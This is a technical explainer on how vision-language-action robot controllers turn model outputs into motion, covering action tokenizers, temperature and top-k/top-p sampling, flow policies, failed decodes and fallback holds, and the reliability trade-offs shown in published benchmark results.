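# Random sampling in language-model-style robot controllers: reliability risks and safeguards

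## How a language-model-style policy moves a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. With RT-2 in 2023, Google researchers began to treat motor commands like words, so the network produces a movement one symbol at a time, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

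A chatbot computes a probability for every possible next word and then usually draws one at random. A robot controller of the same design can draw its next movement in the same way. Anyone who configures such a controller or judges whether it is fit to run needs to know which hazards come from the random draw and which would remain if the robot always executed the model's most likely command.

### From camera to motor

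In this example, a robot arm is told to put a cup on a tray. It accepts ten commands a second, each with seven dimensions: the gripper's displacement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and the opening of its fingers. One command can move the gripper at most 5 cm in either direction along an axis, so the gripper's top speed along one axis is 0.5 m/s.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three components that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a list of vectors, roughly one per patch. A language backbone, a large transformer of the kind behind chatbots, combines those vectors with the instruction and often with the arm's joint readings. An action decoder turns the result into commands.

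A language-model-style decoder needs a finite vocabulary, but motion is continuous, so a tokenizer converts motion commands into discrete tokens. The most common kind divides the range of each dimension into equal bins, usually 256, and each bin number is one action token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes this method before proposing a replacement. For the example arm, a range of −5 to +5 cm gives bins 0.39 mm wide. The model predicts one action chunk at a time, which is a short sequence of future commands. Here, a chunk is eight steps, or 0.8 seconds of motion. With seven dimensions per step, each chunk contains 56 tokens, so the arm uses 70 tokens a second.

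The network produces those 56 tokens in order, the seven for the first step first. Each one depends on the image, the instruction and every token already chosen:

$$\pi_\theta(T_1,\dots,T_{56}\mid o,\ell)=\prod_{k=1}^{56}\pi_\theta(T_k\mid o,\ell,T_1,\dots,T_{k-1})$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $\theta$ the network's weights. This is the autoregressive factorization that language models use for text. An odd token early in the chunk therefore spoils more than its own dimension, because the network computes all later tokens as if that token were correct.

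The detokenizer then converts each bin number back to the value at the bin's centre. If the bins are numbered from 0 to 255, bin 192 in the forward dimension becomes a displacement of +25.2 mm. After 56 such lookups, the chunk is a table of numbers with eight rows and seven columns, and the robot's software sends out one row every tenth of a second.

No row drives a motor directly. Software first converts the wanted gripper position into joint angles (inverse kinematics), and a low-level controller then pulls each joint towards its target. A common choice is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which applies a torque

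$$u = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. This loop typically runs several hundred to a thousand times a second on research arms. It knows nothing about cups or trays. It tracks a bad target as faithfully as a good one, within whatever speed and torque limits the manufacturer has set.

The network is far slower than that loop. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* gives timings for one current NVIDIA model on a computer small enough to fit on a robot. The unoptimized software took about 126 ms to turn an image into a finished chunk, including 48 ms for the backbone and 68 ms for the action decoder. Lower-precision arithmetic and a rearranged computation cut the total to 40 ms, or 25 chunks a second. Chunks make up for the difference in speed because the robot can carry out commands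 it already has while the network computes.

### Drawing one token

At each position the network outputs a score, or logit, $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores first:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring bin, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. Suppose only three bins for the arm's forward displacement have scores high enough to matter: bin 192 with 4, bin 193 with 3, and bin 64 with 0. Bins 192 and 193 produce almost the same movement, but bin 64 sends the gripper backwards.

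| Temperature | Bin 192 (+25.2 mm) | Bin 193 (+25.6 mm) | Bin 64 (−24.8 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |

Whether the arm takes the 192 or the 193 hardly matters. In this case, the temperature mainly changes how often the arm jerks backwards, from about one draw in 3,400 to one in 13.

Three decoding rules restrict the draw. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest probability, so the temperature has no effect. *Top-k* decoding keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those. *Top-p* decoding keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales and draws in the same way. With $k=2$, the backward jerk is impossible at any temperature. If the software applies the temperature before the cut, as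 is usual, raising the temperature can also enlarge the set that top-p keeps. With $p=0.95$, the jerk is impossible at temperature 1, where the two most probable bins hold 98.7% of the probability, but possible at temperature 2, where they hold only 92.2% and top-p also keeps bin 64.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely command, because it picks the most likely token at each position rather than comparing whole sequences. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B, greedy decoding produces a sequence with probability 0.30 when another has probability 0.36. A controller rarely has time to search for the most likely sequence over 56 positions.

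Most token-based robot models use greedy decoding by default, so random sampling is mostly something an operator switches on. In *SCALE*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe greedy decoding as the fixed pipeline of most autoregressive VLA models. They object that it commits to one action and overlooks the alternatives when several are plausible, and they propose raising the temperature only when the network's own scores look uncertain.

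### Starting from noise

The other main design, a flow or diffusion policy, outputs continuous commands instead of tokens and normally uses randomness. It starts with a vector of random numbers the size of a whole chunk of commands and turns it into that chunk over a few passes through the network.

In the flow version, training takes a recorded chunk $a$ and a random vector $z$ from a standard normal distribution and mixes them, $I_t = t\,a+(1-t)\,z$, with $t$ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (pure motion). The network $b_t$ learns to predict the direction from noise to motion, $a-z$, from the mixture and the observation. At run time the controller draws a fresh $z$, sets $a_0=z$ and follows the predicted directions in $N$ small steps:

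$$a_{t+1/N}=a_t+\tfrac{1}{N}\,b_t(a_t\mid o)$$

Diffusion policies use a related procedure that removes noise in stages and, in its standard form, needs more passes. They generate all the commands in a chunk together, which avoids the delay of decoding one token at a time. That delay matters at higher control rates. With simple binning, a two-armed robot with 14 command dimensions at 50 Hz would need 700 tokens a second, which is one reason Pertsch's group and others have developed compressed tokenizers.

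*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a flow policy's output is a deterministic function of the observation and the starting noise $z$. If an engineer fixes $z$, for instance at zero, the policy produces the same action chunk every time it receives the same input. A flow policy has no softmax temperature to set, but the engineer can shrink the starting noise.

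Fixing the noise barely changed success rates when Pan's group tested the same flow policies on three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, completing a kitchen sequence and hanging a tool. The policies succeeded in 97%, 99% and 80% of runs with random noise, and in 97%, 99% and 78% with zero noise. Averaging the output over 64 noise draws also had little effect, with success rates of 95%, 97% and 76%. Averaging should do much more harm if the usual argument for generative policies applies, which is that demonstrators solve the same situation in different ways, such as going left or right around an obstacle, and a network trained to output one average answer will steer into the middle. But when the researchers plotted many draws from a single ambiguous state, they found only one cluster, so these policies had little variety to lose. It would be rash to assume the same of a model trained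 on a million recordings from many operators and robots, where distinct strategies for one scene are more likely.

### What the 2026 models do

Among the best-known robot models of 2026, the noise design dominates wherever the developer has disclosed the design at all.

π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April, joins a backbone of 4 billion parameters to an "action expert" of 860 million that generates motion by flow matching. In the experiments that Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, report, the expert takes five denoising steps to produce a chunk of 50 commands. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new chunk. Most of the robots run at 50 Hz, which makes that 0.3 or 0.5 seconds between chunks, and one heavier two-armed system runs at 20 Hz; a simple PD controller applies the commands on all of them. Action tokens survive only in training, where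 they supply a learning signal for the backbone. The training also simulates delays of up to 240 ms between image and command. Since October the company has offered its latest models through a hosted service, which Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced, and a robot that uses it has a network connection inside its control loop.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, also from April, has the same basic design. A vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters feeds a 32-layer diffusion transformer, which denoises its output into continuous motor commands, in four steps by default (NVIDIA, 2026). Its successor, GR00T 2, followed on 9 November, when *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presented NVIDIA's new "world action models". The Chinese technology journalist 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that one diffusion transformer now predicts both the future camera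 images and the robot's actions, and that a Turbo version needs about 124 ms per prediction. NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December.

Google is the exception on disclosure because the model card for its on-device robot model gives no decoding method. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the Gemini Robotics 2 family in July, including a model for whole humanoids and a smaller one that runs on the robot itself. The smaller model's card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes the output as "robot actions as numerical values". An outside assessor cannot tell from the card whether two runs on the same image would produce the same command. The card does recommend low-level controllers for collision-free motion and hardware-specific safety mechanisms underneath the model.

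General-purpose chat models have begun to control robots too. According to 易, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the RoboLab-120 benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per inference. The example arm would use up 23 chunks in that time, so a model this slow has to do the high-level planning and leave the moment-to-moment motion to a faster system.

### Learning from demonstrations

All of these designs rest largely on behavior cloning: people operate robots by hand, software records what the cameras saw and what the operator commanded, and the network learns to reproduce the commands. One large public collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million recordings from 22 types of robot. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training minimizes

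$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},\ell)\right]$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to what the operator did.

With binned tokens, the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded bin. It is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a neighbouring bin, 0.39 mm away, or to one 9 cm away. The formula also has no term for collisions or force. The network may well learn from the data that neighbouring bins are alike, but the objective does not require the last fraction of a percent of probability to fall on harmless bins. Random sampling will eventually select a bin from that fraction, while greedy decoding will do so only if that bin has the highest score.

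Researchers usually test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks in which a single arm does things such as moving bowls and opening drawers. Many papers report results on four subsets of ten tasks each, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. The main measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot completed the task. It doesn't distinguish between an arm that stops short of a cup and one that sweeps the cup off the table. Pan's group trained π0, a predecessor of π0.7, on all 130 tasks, once as a flow policy and once as a plain regression policy with no noise. The two performed comparably.

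### Why a bad draw costs more than in text

A chatbot's operator can delete or resample a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but a robot's motion can't be replaced once it has happened. Li and colleagues point out that a content filter cannot correct a misapplied surgical tool after the fact. Choi and colleagues note that even a greedy choice goes straight to execution and often changes the scene irreversibly. If a robot knocks a cup to the floor, the next camera image shows it there, and the policy has to continue from that state.

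A single token at the end of its range moves the example arm's gripper 5 cm in a tenth of a second. A whole chunk of such tokens would move it 40 cm before the network's next observation could affect the motion. The controller samples 70 tokens a second, or 252,000 an hour, so a dangerous token with an average probability of one in a million per draw will occur about once every four hours of motion. Greedy decoding removes the risk of drawing such an unlikely token. But if the network ranks a dangerous token first, greedy decoding will select it every time the same input recurs, whereas random sampling would sometimes select another.

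## Choosing how motion is turned into tokens

The damage from one badly drawn token depends on what the tokens represent. With some tokenizers, it shifts the example arm's gripper by less than half a millimetre, and with others it can reverse a whole chunk. Engineers choose the tokenizer before training, because the network learns to predict only that tokenizer's symbols. An operator can't change it afterwards the way they can change the temperature.

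### Bins

Rounding a displacement command to the centre of its bin changes it by at most half a bin, or 0.195 mm. These errors can add up over an episode, but the error in a single command is far smaller than a robot can tolerate when picking up a cup.

One wrong token changes one number in one of the chunk's eight rows. Suppose the arm should move steadily forward, using bin 192 at every step, for a total of 20.2 cm. If one draw gives bin 193 instead, the gripper ends 0.39 mm too far forward. If it gives bin 64, the gripper ends 5 cm short. An error from one end of the range to the other shifts the final position by 10 cm. Because the commands are displacements, the offset remains until the policy corrects it from a new image.

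Slips of a few bins are mostly harmless. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, added random noise to every movement command of working policies in Robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks. Noise equivalent to at most 3.5 mm per axis on the example arm left success rates at 94%, 100% and 82% on three tasks, against 97%, 100% and 79% without noise. At 15 mm they fell to 17%, 64% and 3%. The danger therefore lies in the distant bins, which the usual training loss penalizes no more than near ones. Its slope with respect to the score $\ell_j$ of a wrong bin shows why:

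$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \ell_j}\left(-\log p_{\text{correct}}\right)=p_j$$

Training lowers a wrong bin's score in proportion to the probability the network currently gives it, regardless of how far it is from the correct bin. Suppose two networks both give the correct bin, 192, a probability of 0.9, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on bin 193 and the other puts it on bin 64. Both have a loss of 0.105, but at temperature 1 the first is off by an average of 0.04 mm per draw and the second by 5 mm. Greedy decoding picks bin 192 in both cases, so the hazard here comes only from random sampling.

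Binning can also make a network learn poorly when time steps are short, a problem unrelated to random sampling. Pertsch and colleagues trained a small network to predict a smooth curve through four given points, dividing the same curve into between 25 and 800 time steps. With binning, the prediction error rose steeply as the steps got shorter, until the network just repeated the first value. When a smooth motion is divided into short time steps, each value is almost the same as the previous one, so copying gives a low loss and leaves little training signal for learning more.

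Long sequences are also slow to generate. *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a small policy on a workstation graphics card. Generating a 32-step chunk took 381 ms as 224 bin tokens, but only 20 to 24 ms with tokenizers that compress the chunk into eight tokens.

### Frequencies instead of steps

FAST, the tokenizer that Pertsch and colleagues proposed, compresses a chunk in roughly the way that JPEG compresses an image:

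1. It rescales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a dimension's eight values as eight coefficients. The first describes the average level of the motion and the later ones describe ever faster wiggles.
3. It multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of the small ones into zeros.
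4. It lists the coefficients of all seven dimensions, lowest frequency first, and shortens the list with byte-pair encoding. This method, which language models also use, gives frequent combinations of symbols a token of their own.

For the example arm, in its standard orthonormal form, the transform of one dimension is

$$c_k=\alpha_k\sum_{n=0}^{7}a_n\cos\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{16},\qquad \alpha_0=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 8},\quad \alpha_{k>0}=\tfrac12$$

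Suppose −1 and 1 correspond to −50 and +50 mm. A steady forward motion of 25 mm per step has $a_n=0.5$ throughout, so $c_0=1.41$ and all the other coefficients are zero. After step 3, the motion is represented by the list 14, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Decoding returns 24.75 mm per step, a rounding error of 0.25 mm.

Because the list is compact, each number affects more of the motion. If a wrong token turns the 14 into a 13, every step changes by 1.8 mm and the gripper ends 14 mm short. If it turns the 14 into −14, the gripper ends 20 cm behind its starting point instead of 20 cm ahead. One token often stands for several coefficients, possibly from different dimensions, so a single bad draw can also disturb the gripper's height and rotation. The training loss offers even less protection here than with bins, since two FAST tokens with neighbouring IDs may have nothing in common.

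### Learned codebooks

A learned tokenizer replaces the fixed formula with two small networks, an encoder and a decoder, trained together. The encoder compresses the chunk into a few vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a finite codebook, and the decoder rebuilds the chunk from those entries. In vector quantization, the codebook is a learned list and the quantizer picks the nearest entry. Finite scalar quantization needs no list because it rounds each coordinate of the vector to one of a few levels. Four coordinates with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 possible tokens. QueST, a common baseline, turns 32 steps of motion into eight such tokens.

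Each token influences the decoder's whole output, so one wrong token can distort every command in the chunk by an amount that is hard to predict. The decoder returns numbers for any combination of tokens, but it was trained only on combinations that the encoder produced from recorded motion. Chen and colleagues prove that low training losses do not limit the decoder's output for other combinations. Adding an arbitrarily large offset to any decoder's output for every combination that never occurs in the data leaves both training losses unchanged. The reconstruction loss does not involve those combinations, and the policy's loss does not involve the decoder.

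Limiting the output range bounds the error, but the example arm can still move 40 cm in the wrong direction over a chunk.

Softmax sampling without a cut-off can produce any combination of tokens, including ones that never appear in the encoded demonstrations. Greedy policies also regularly produced such combinations in Chen's simulated runs.

### Ordered tokens

*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for an action tokenizer: it should produce few tokens, decode every possible token sequence into a valid chunk, and order tokens from most to least important. According to the paper, bins meet only the second requirement, FAST meets the first and third, and earlier learned codebooks meet the first and second.

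The researchers' own tokenizer, OAT (ordered action tokenization), uses a learned codebook but changes how it is trained. For each recorded chunk, training keeps only the first $K$ of eight tokens, with $K$ chosen at random, and replaces the others with a blank. The decoder must still rebuild all 32 steps, so the encoder learns to put the overall movement into the first tokens and the corrections into the last ones. On the ten long tasks of LIBERO, policies that used one, two, four or eight tokens succeeded in 12%, 40%, 46% and 56% of episodes. Without the random shortening, success with eight tokens fell to 35%.

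In an ordered sequence, the harm from a wrong token depends on its position. A wrong first token can send the arm towards the wrong place, and every later token then refines the wrong movement, whereas a wrong eighth token should mainly reduce precision. This is consistent with the real-robot trials, where the arm, when using fewer than four tokens, often came close to the goal but failed at the final insertion.

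Zhan and colleagues make the corrections explicit in ReAT (residual action tokenization). Their tokenizer starts from an empty draft of the chunk, encodes the difference between the draft and the recorded motion as one token, updates the draft and repeats. With eight tokens, ReAT succeeded 71% of the time on the same ten tasks, compared with 61% for OAT in the same test. On a real robot stacking buckets, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for OAT. A token's correction depends on the current draft, so a wrong early token also changes the effect of later ones. Later tokens could in principle repair the error, but the policy is not trained to do this because its training includes only correct beginnings.

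ActionCodec2, from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec2*, uses no neural network. Each symbol stands for a fixed small motion. The encoder keeps track of the position that the decoder has reached and picks the motion that brings it back within a set tolerance of the recording. For a range of motion $\Delta$ per step and a tolerance $\epsilon$, one axis needs

$$N=\left\lceil 1+\frac{\Delta}{2\epsilon}\right\rceil$$

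different motions. The example arm has $\Delta=100$ mm, so a tolerance of 5 mm requires 11 motions, 10 mm apart. A slip to the neighbouring motion then costs 10 mm instead of the 0.39 mm of a fine bin. The tokenizer merges motions that often occur together into one token, so a bad draw can affect several dimensions, but only over neighbouring steps. The tolerance is a promise about encoding recorded motion. It doesn't cover a policy that predicts the wrong motion.

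### Sequences that decode to nothing

A policy can output any sequence of tokens, including ones that no encoder would produce, so Liu and colleagues insist that every sequence decode. Bins meet this requirement automatically, since any 56 bin numbers fill the table of eight rows and seven columns. FAST does not guarantee this, because its tokens expand into different numbers of coefficients and the example arm needs exactly 56. If the policy replaces a token that expands into three coefficients with one that expands into two, and the rest of the sequence stays the same, the list has 55 entries and the software cannot arrange it into a chunk.

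Adding a zero at the end would restore the length but leave every coefficient after the missing one in the wrong position. If the missing entry is the first coefficient for vertical displacement, the first rotation's coefficient takes its place, the second rotation's takes the first's, and so on through the list. This error can at least be detected from the wrong length, whereas a wrong token that expands to the right number of coefficients decodes without any warning.

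Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens with a FAST policy for the bucket-stacking task. They used all 300 test windows from nine held-out demonstrations. When they encoded the expert's actions, all 300 sequences decoded. When the policy sampled tokens at temperature 1 from the ten most probable at each position, 263 sequences (87.67%) were invalid. With greedy decoding, 251 (83.67%) were still invalid. Every invalid sequence produced a number of coefficients other than the 112 in a valid chunk.

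Random sampling thus accounts for very little of the problem. Always taking the most probable token rescued only 12 windows on balance. The network had not learned to keep count, so turning off sampling would have done almost nothing to make this controller more reliable.

These numbers describe one small policy, which the researchers trained on 90 demonstrations and checked offline on recorded images, so they are not a general failure rate for FAST. On LIBERO, Dong and colleagues got 92.8% success from FAST with a large model already trained on robot data. A policy that lost five out of six chunks could hardly score that high. The gap between the two results is a good reason to run the same check, which needs only recorded images and a counter, on any FAST controller before it moves a robot.

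### After a failed decode

When decoding fails, the software still has to send the robot a command. Liu and colleagues recommend telling it to stay put, arguing that stopping is better than executing scrambled coefficients. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives: pad the sequence, cut it short, reject it, or constrain decoding so that invalid sequences cannot arise. Padding and cutting keep the robot moving, but in an unintended direction.

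Rejecting a sequence and drawing again works only with random sampling, because greedy decoding returns the same sequence for the same input. Greedy decoding can also turn one failure into a permanent stall. If the arm holds still, the next image is almost identical, and the policy is likely to produce the same invalid sequence again. Random sampling could eventually produce a valid sequence, but at the valid rate in Zhan's check, this would take about eight draws on average, even if the draws were independent.

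"Stay put" also has to be coded carefully, because sending zeros can move the robot. If the training data for one axis ran from −3 to +5 cm, a zero on FAST's normalized scale decodes to +1 cm, so an eight-step chunk of zeros moves the arm forward 8 cm. If the commands are absolute joint angles, zeros would move the robot towards its zero pose. A zero in the gripper dimension may half-open the fingers and drop the cup. A proper hold sends zero displacement in real units, or repeats the last position, and leaves the gripper command unchanged.

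Even a correct hold can be dangerous. An arm that is pressing on something keeps pressing, because the low-level controller still drives it towards the last target. An arm that stops while pouring continues to pour, one that stops over a conveyor belt stays in the path of whatever arrives next, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over. In such tasks, the fallback has to be a planned motion to a safe state, in which the robot can remain without causing harm, such as the arm raised clear of the belt with its brakes on.

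Frequent holds also cause tasks to fail. Dong and colleagues ran LIBERO against a 20 Hz real-time clock and sent zero motion whenever no command was ready. FAST's success rate fell from 92.8% to 35.9%. The holds came from slow decoding rather than invalid output, and old images probably contributed to the drop. Still, a controller that often fails to decode would face similar interruptions.

### Why most predictions miss the recorded tokens

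Even when all of a policy's predictions decode, they rarely match the demonstrations exactly. Chen and colleagues trained policies with 22 learned tokenizers on each of three Robomimic tasks, for a total of 66 combinations. In two combinations, the tokenizer had collapsed and used only two different sequences for all its training data. In each of the other 64, at least 96.2% of greedy predictions on held-out data differed from the encoding of the expert's actions in one or more tokens.

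Many of these mismatches are harmless, since the better tokenizers in the same study supported success rates above 80%. Often the predicted tokens decode to a similar motion or to another good way of doing the task. With FAST-style compression, different tokens can decode to the same motion, because byte-pair encoding could group the same coefficients in several ways.

*TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda et al., 2026) uses this during training by picking one of the equivalent groupings at random each time. This raised success on LIBERO from 36.0% to 42.8% when the model was trained on a sixteenth of the data, but made little difference with the full dataset. This random choice happens only in training, so the robot runs as before.

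Equivalent token sequences complicate greedy decoding, though. If three sequences with probability 0.2 each produce one motion, and a single sequence with probability 0.3 produces another, the most likely sequence produces the less likely motion.

A mismatch is therefore neither a sign of failure nor, for the most part, a product of random sampling. What counts is how far the decoded motion is off. Chen and colleagues separate the two in a bound on the average error $J$ of a decoded chunk:

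$$J\le \mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}\,M$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}$ is the tokenizer's average reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ is the policy's training loss, and $M$ is the average error of the chunks whose tokens don't match. The constant $c$ is 1 for sampling and about 1.44 for greedy decoding, so the bound is no tighter for greedy decoding. A lower policy loss makes mismatches rarer, but neither it nor $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}$ controls $M$.

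Restricting the policy to sequences that occur in the encoded demonstrations reduced success in 53 of the 66 combinations, by 15 to 20 percentage points on average depending on the task. Those sequences were often wrong for the new situation.

A better remedy is to train the tokenizer to tolerate wrong tokens. Chen's group swapped some tokens for nearby codebook entries during training and required the decoder to rebuild the original motion. This reduced the largest error among several sampled chunks, and the reduction grew with the number of samples, so the method helps most with the rare bad draws that matter for safety. Combined with a second change that makes the tokens easier to predict, it raised success on a real robot arm from 19% to 57% in stacking blocks and from 19% to 54% in hanging cups. These figures are averages over five tokenizers with 30 trials each.

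The share of correctly predicted tokens is thus a poor measure of a controller. The error of the decoded motion in millimetres, including its worst cases over many draws, is more informative. The tokenizer's rounding error is also a poor guide. In Zhan's comparison, ReAT's squared error in reproducing recorded motion was over 400 times that of bins, yet bins gave by far the worse policy.

### What speaks for each choice

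The published success rates on LIBERO vary more between studies than between tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Zhan and colleagues: small policy, ten long tasks | Shirai and colleagues: 3-billion-parameter backbone, 40 tasks | Dong and colleagues: model pretrained on robot data, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 12% | 90% | not tested |
| FAST | 21% | 86–92% | 93% |
| Learned codebooks | 66% | 83% | 89–95% |
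| OAT | 61% | not tested | 91–96% |
| ReAT | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| ActionCodec2 | not tested | not tested | 97–98% |

Bins perform very poorly in the first column but are competitive in the second. The second study used a much larger network, but it also used shorter chunks, with 70 bin tokens instead of 224, and included easier tasks. ReAT and ActionCodec2 each score highest in the paper that introduced them, so their leads over the next-best method deserve some caution.

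Bins are appealing because their failures are easy to understand. Every output can be decoded into a motion, a wrong token changes only one number, and an engineer can read a token as a displacement and write a rule that blocks it. Bins suit arms with few dimensions and low command rates.

FAST makes higher rates practical and works well with large pretrained models, but it needs a validity check and a tested fallback. Fitting its vocabulary to suitable data also helps. Shirai and colleagues got 85.7% with the released general-purpose version and 92.4% after rebuilding the vocabulary from recordings of a similar arm.

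Learned codebooks are the strongest option for small policies that must respond quickly, and OAT can also stop after a few tokens when time is short. They are weakest on unfamiliar motion. In Dong's comparison, OAT policies succeeded in only 13% to 19% of episodes in SimplerEnv, a simulated test whose scenes were absent from training, while FAST reached 86% and ActionCodec2 91% to 94%. ActionCodec2 also releases each command as soon as its tokens are complete, which kept success at 91% in the real-time test, where FAST dropped to 36%. However, ActionCodec2 has a coarser step between neighbouring motions.

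For the example arm, with seven dimensions and ten commands a second, the network has 0.8 seconds to generate the 56 tokens in each chunk. Bins are still a sensible choice if the network can produce a token in under 14 ms.

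## Choosing how randomly to draw each command

The tokenizer is set during training, but an operator can change the temperature or the cut-off at any time by editing a configuration file. In published tests with temperatures up to 1, these changes shifted average success rates by at most about seven percentage points. They can also change how often a robot draws a dangerous command by a factor of many thousands, even though the success rate may barely move.

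### Fixed temperatures and cut-offs

Choi and colleagues compared their adaptive method, SCALE, with the usual decoding rules on two models. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, predicts one command at a time as seven bin tokens. π0-FAST, a version of π0, predicts whole chunks as FAST tokens. Each success rate below covers 40 LIBERO tasks with 50 episodes per task, repeated with three random seeds.

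| Decoding rule | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75.7% | 91.2% |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 76.7% | 84.3% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 77.2% | 86.2% |
| SCALE | 81.5% | 93.0% |

The researchers tested OpenVLA at ten fixed settings, with temperatures from 0.3 to 1, and all ten scored between 76.2% and 77.2%. The averages in the table varied by 0.4 to 0.8 points from seed to seed, so any benefit over greedy decoding is small. The sweep stopped at temperature 1, so it doesn't support using higher temperatures.

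With π0-FAST, sampling at temperature 1 raised the failure rate from 8.8% to 15.7%. Choi's group points to the model's larger vocabulary (2,048 action tokens, compared with 256 for OpenVLA), which means a higher temperature spreads probability over many more irrelevant tokens. The tokenizer probably contributes too, since one wrong FAST token can distort a whole chunk of commands. OpenVLA also gets a new image after each command, while π0-FAST plans ten commands at a time in this test. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

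The ranking changed again when the researchers ran π0-FAST on four SimplerEnv tasks. Greedy decoding succeeded in 34.4% of episodes, temperature 1 in 35.4% and top-k in 41.7%. Almost all of the top-k gain came from one task, placing a spoon on a towel, where success rose from 20.8% to 48.6%. An operator therefore needs to test a temperature again before using it with a different model or task.

### A temperature that follows the model's doubt

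SCALE sets a new temperature for every token. It compares the network's probabilities $p$ with two reference distributions. The confident reference $q^{\text{low}}$ puts $1-\epsilon$ on the network's top token and spreads the tiny remainder over the others. The uncertain reference $q^{\text{high}}$ gives all $V$ tokens the same probability. The method then computes

$$u=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\text{low}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\text{high}}),\qquad \tau=\frac{T_0}{1+e^{-u}}$$

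where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and $T_0$ is the highest temperature allowed. When $p$ is closer to the confident reference, $u$ is negative and the temperature drops towards zero.

Choi and colleagues present $u$ as a measure of both the confidence in the top token and the spread of the whole distribution. But writing out the two divergences shows that the spread cancels. Apart from a negligible term, only the top token's probability $p_{\max}$ remains:

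$$u=(1-p_{\max})\ln\frac{V-1}{\epsilon}-\ln V$$

With 256 bins, $T_0=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-12}$ (the best-performing value in the paper), SCALE's temperature rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of top-token probabilities. The temperature is 0.02 when the top token has a probability of 95%, 0.10 at 90%, 0.75 at 80% and 0.98 at 72%.

The formula doesn't account for how far apart the competing motions are. In the earlier three-bin example, the top bin had a probability of 72% and its neighbour had most of the rest. SCALE would set the temperature to 0.98 there, even though the uncertainty between those two bins is harmless. The controller would then draw bin 64, which jerks the arm backward, about 1.2% of the time, whereas greedy decoding would never draw it.

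Randomness accounts for only part of SCALE's gain, because the method also changes how the network processes the image. When uncertainty rises above its recent average, SCALE flattens the attention weights in the visual encoder, so that more of the scene influences the result. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 52.7% of episodes with greedy decoding, 58.0% with the adaptive temperature alone, 56.0% with the adaptive attention alone and 63.3% with both. The best fixed temperature reached 55.4%, which is 2.6 points below the adaptive temperature alone. The researchers had tuned SCALE on these ten tasks, though they kept the same settings for all their other tests.

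On a real arm, SCALE also raised success on three familiar pick-and-place tasks (24 trials each) from 36% to 56% with OpenVLA and from 72% to 86% with π0-FAST. Greedy decoding was the only baseline in these trials, so a fixed temperature might have achieved some of the same gain.

### Sampling around a median

Some continuous policies let an operator choose between a fixed output and a random one without retraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a network to output 21 quantiles for every number in a chunk. The quantile at level $r$ is the value that the recorded command stays below with probability $r$. For a prediction $q_r$ and a recorded value $a$, training minimizes

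$$\max\{\,r(a-q_r),\;(r-1)(a-q_r)\,\}$$

At level 0.9, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the prediction until about 90% of the recorded values lie below it.

By default the robot executes the median, which is the same every time for the same input. To sample, the software draws a level from a window around 0.5 and looks up the corresponding value. Narrowing the window works much like lowering the temperature, but also rules out values whose levels fall outside it.

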